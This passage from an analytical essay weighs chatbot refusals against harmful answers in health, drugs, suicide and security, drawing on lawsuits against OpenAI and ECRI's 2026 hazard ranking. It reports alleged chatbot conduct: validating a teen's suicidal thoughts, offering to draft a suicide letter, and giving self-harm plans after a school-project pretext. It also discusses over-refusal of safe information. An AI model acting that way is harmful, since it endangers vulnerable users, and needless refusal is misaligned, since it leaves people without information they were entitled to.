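Unlike chatbots, doctors sometimes have a duty to act against a patient's wishes. Mehrotra, the doctor who worked on McBain's study of chatbots and suicide, says in O'Brien and Ortutay's *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2025) that he has to intervene when he thinks a patient is at high risk, even if that means temporarily restricting the patient's liberty.

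There are good reasons not to treat an AI provider as a doctor. Doctors accept a person as a patient, can examine them and can follow up. The state also gives doctors and pharmacists control over prescription medicines, so a patient they turn away may have nowhere else to go. An AI provider usually can't examine users or follow up with them, and it controls no medicines. It isn't quite like a librarian either, because a librarian hands over a published book, while a model can write new instructions for one reader's circumstances and correct that reader's mistakes.

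The comparison to a passer-by is also poor because many people already rely on chatbots. ECRI cites an OpenAI analysis in which more than 40 million people a day turned to ChatGPT for health information, and OpenAI offers a product for this use. People who rely on a service may stop looking for help elsewhere. Common law generally requires someone who begins a rescue to take reasonable care, even if they had no duty to begin. By analogy, a chatbot that has talked with a suicidal user for an hour would owe that user more than a chatbot that has just received a first message.

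OpenAI's own statements don't fit any one of these roles. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote of "a deep responsibility to help those who need it most". It also said it wasn't referring users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy, though it might report imminent threats to other people. This is closer to a librarian's confidentiality than to a doctor's duty to intervene. OpenAI has taken a narrower view of its duties in court. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers its response to a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn.

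### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

The best-known evidence that answers can do severe harm comes from the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, in April 2025. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, his parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became his "closest confidant" over thousands of exchanges, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and tried to displace his family. His parents also allege that it offered to draft a suicide letter and, in his last hours, gave him detailed information related to how he died. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds the allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material with technology that it chose not to use in conversations about self-harm.

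OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer later.

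In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took charge. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability.

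Other plaintiffs have sued over different kinds of harm. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and in April a federal judge declined to halt the case (Daily Journal, 2026). A Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Families have also sued over deaths that followed drug advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe.

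These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes many of them. O'Brien and Ortutay also describe evidence of harmful answers that doesn't depend on the courts. In an August 2025 test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually began with warnings, but once the researchers said the material was for a presentation or a school project, it gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury.

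If the allegations are true, they justify refusing some requests, but not a general rule of refusing when in doubt. A request for help with a suicide letter from a teenager who has disclosed suicidal thoughts isn't a borderline case, and few critics of over-refusal would want a model to comply. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped also blamed features such as flattery, humanlike mannerisms and a memory of intimate details, which run through a whole conversation and would remain even if the model refused more questions.

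Refusing by topic might not have helped 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026. According to his father's lawsuit, the conversations darkened after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and no sensible filter would block Stoic philosophy. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that his father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. The suit also alleges that when Mathias later asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His family is suing partly over what the chatbot failed to do, so a polite refusal with no follow-up might not have satisfied them either.

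The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the total harm. If ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate implies that about a million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If ChatGPT's replies changed these users' risk of death by one in 100,000, there would be about ten more or ten fewer deaths in each week's group of a million. Nobody has measured this effect, so even its direction is uncertain.

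People also disagree about whether many small losses can ever morally outweigh a death. Someone who thinks they can't will accept a great deal of inconvenience to prevent one suicide. But some losses from refusal are large. A person who doesn't learn that an opioid and a sedative are dangerous to take together may die, so the choice is sometimes between two risks of death.

### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

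ECRI named the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare as the top health technology hazard for 2026. It bases its annual list on member surveys, literature reviews, laboratory tests of devices and investigations of safety incidents, according to Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report*. The ranking therefore reflects expert judgement about the danger, not a count of injuries. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI tested general chatbots and left out health applications such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

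ECRI's main concern is that chatbots give wrong answers confidently. It asked one chatbot whether an electrode used in electrosurgery could go over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could, and following that advice could have burned the patient. The question isn't dangerous, so a safety filter would have no reason to block it. It would have been best for the chatbot to answer correctly, and next best to abstain.

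The ranking therefore supports caution about unreliable answers far more than refusal to discuss sensitive subjects. ECRI recommends that users learn the tools' limitations and check answers with a knowledgeable source, and that health systems train clinicians and audit the tools. It ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information second, so it also treats missing information as a hazard.

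### Why mistaken refusals are hard to see

Harm from a mistaken refusal is harder to trace than harm from an answer. If an answer injures someone, the family may look for an explanation, and reporters and lawyers can use the chat log as evidence. A mistaken refusal may leave only one line of text before the user closes the window. If that person takes a dangerous combination of drugs a week later, nothing connects the two events. The public knows about ChatGPT's 2023 refusal to discuss kratom with Sam Nelson only because he later died and a news site examined his conversations.

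People who are wrongly refused may not realise it. Someone who gets a vague answer about a medicine may assume that nothing more is known, and a teenager refused an answer about sex is unlikely to complain. Suing would be even harder, because a plaintiff would have to show that the company had a duty to answer and that the answer would have changed what happened. Most people lose too little to justify paying a lawyer, and the people harmed most may have died. The harms Bernard and Hendrix list from the states' complaints include dangerous advice, encouragement of delusions and misuse of children's data, but not the refusal of safe information.

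This difference could make a well-meaning company too strict. Suppose it learns of one in every 100 harmful answers and one in every 10,000 harmful refusals, and adjusts its filter until it sees equal amounts of harm from each. Refusals would then do 100 times as much harm as answers. Those rates are invented, but the company would err in this direction whenever harmful answers were easier to see than harmful refusals.

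Companies correct some mistaken refusals, as Anthropic did with its biology filter and OpenAI did with low-risk questions about suicide. Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse less, since users may switch to a competitor. But the pressure to refuse less comes mostly from paying customers and from experts who can tell that a refusal was wrong. Security professionals wrote a public letter about Fable 5, but a suicidal person who is refused help is unlikely to complain publicly.

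Providers could estimate how many refusals are mistakes by having clinicians or scientists review a random sample of refused requests, including soft refusals. The sample would include people who never complained. However, the review would require storing and reading sensitive conversations, and it still wouldn't show what happened to those people afterwards.

### How the argument fares in each field

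In ordinary medicine, the known dangers come mostly from wrong answers. That is a reason for a model to abstain when it is unsure, but not to refuse sensitive subjects. For drug use, the argument for refusing justifies declining to suggest a dose for a better high, but not withholding safety warnings.

The case for withholding suicide methods is strong because delay can protect the person asking. This doesn't justify ending the conversation, particularly since few people call a crisis line after seeing its number online.

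In computer security, the case for refusing is weak when someone asks for an explanation of a past attack and much stronger when they ask for a tool that could break into a power grid. The case is strongest in advanced virology, because the worst outcome is enormous and honest scientists usually have colleagues to ask, but those reasons don't apply to school biology.

People who ask about sexual health often have little time or privacy, so the assumption that they can look elsewhere after a refusal is weakest for them. Novelists don't need a working recipe for a nerve agent, but refusing to help them write a killer's thoughts protects nobody.

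When a model refuses to label some material, content moderators may never notice that the missing labels have distorted their data, so they can't count on mistakes being corrected. Refusing to translate a recruitment leaflet is easier to defend, because a recruiter could use the translation.
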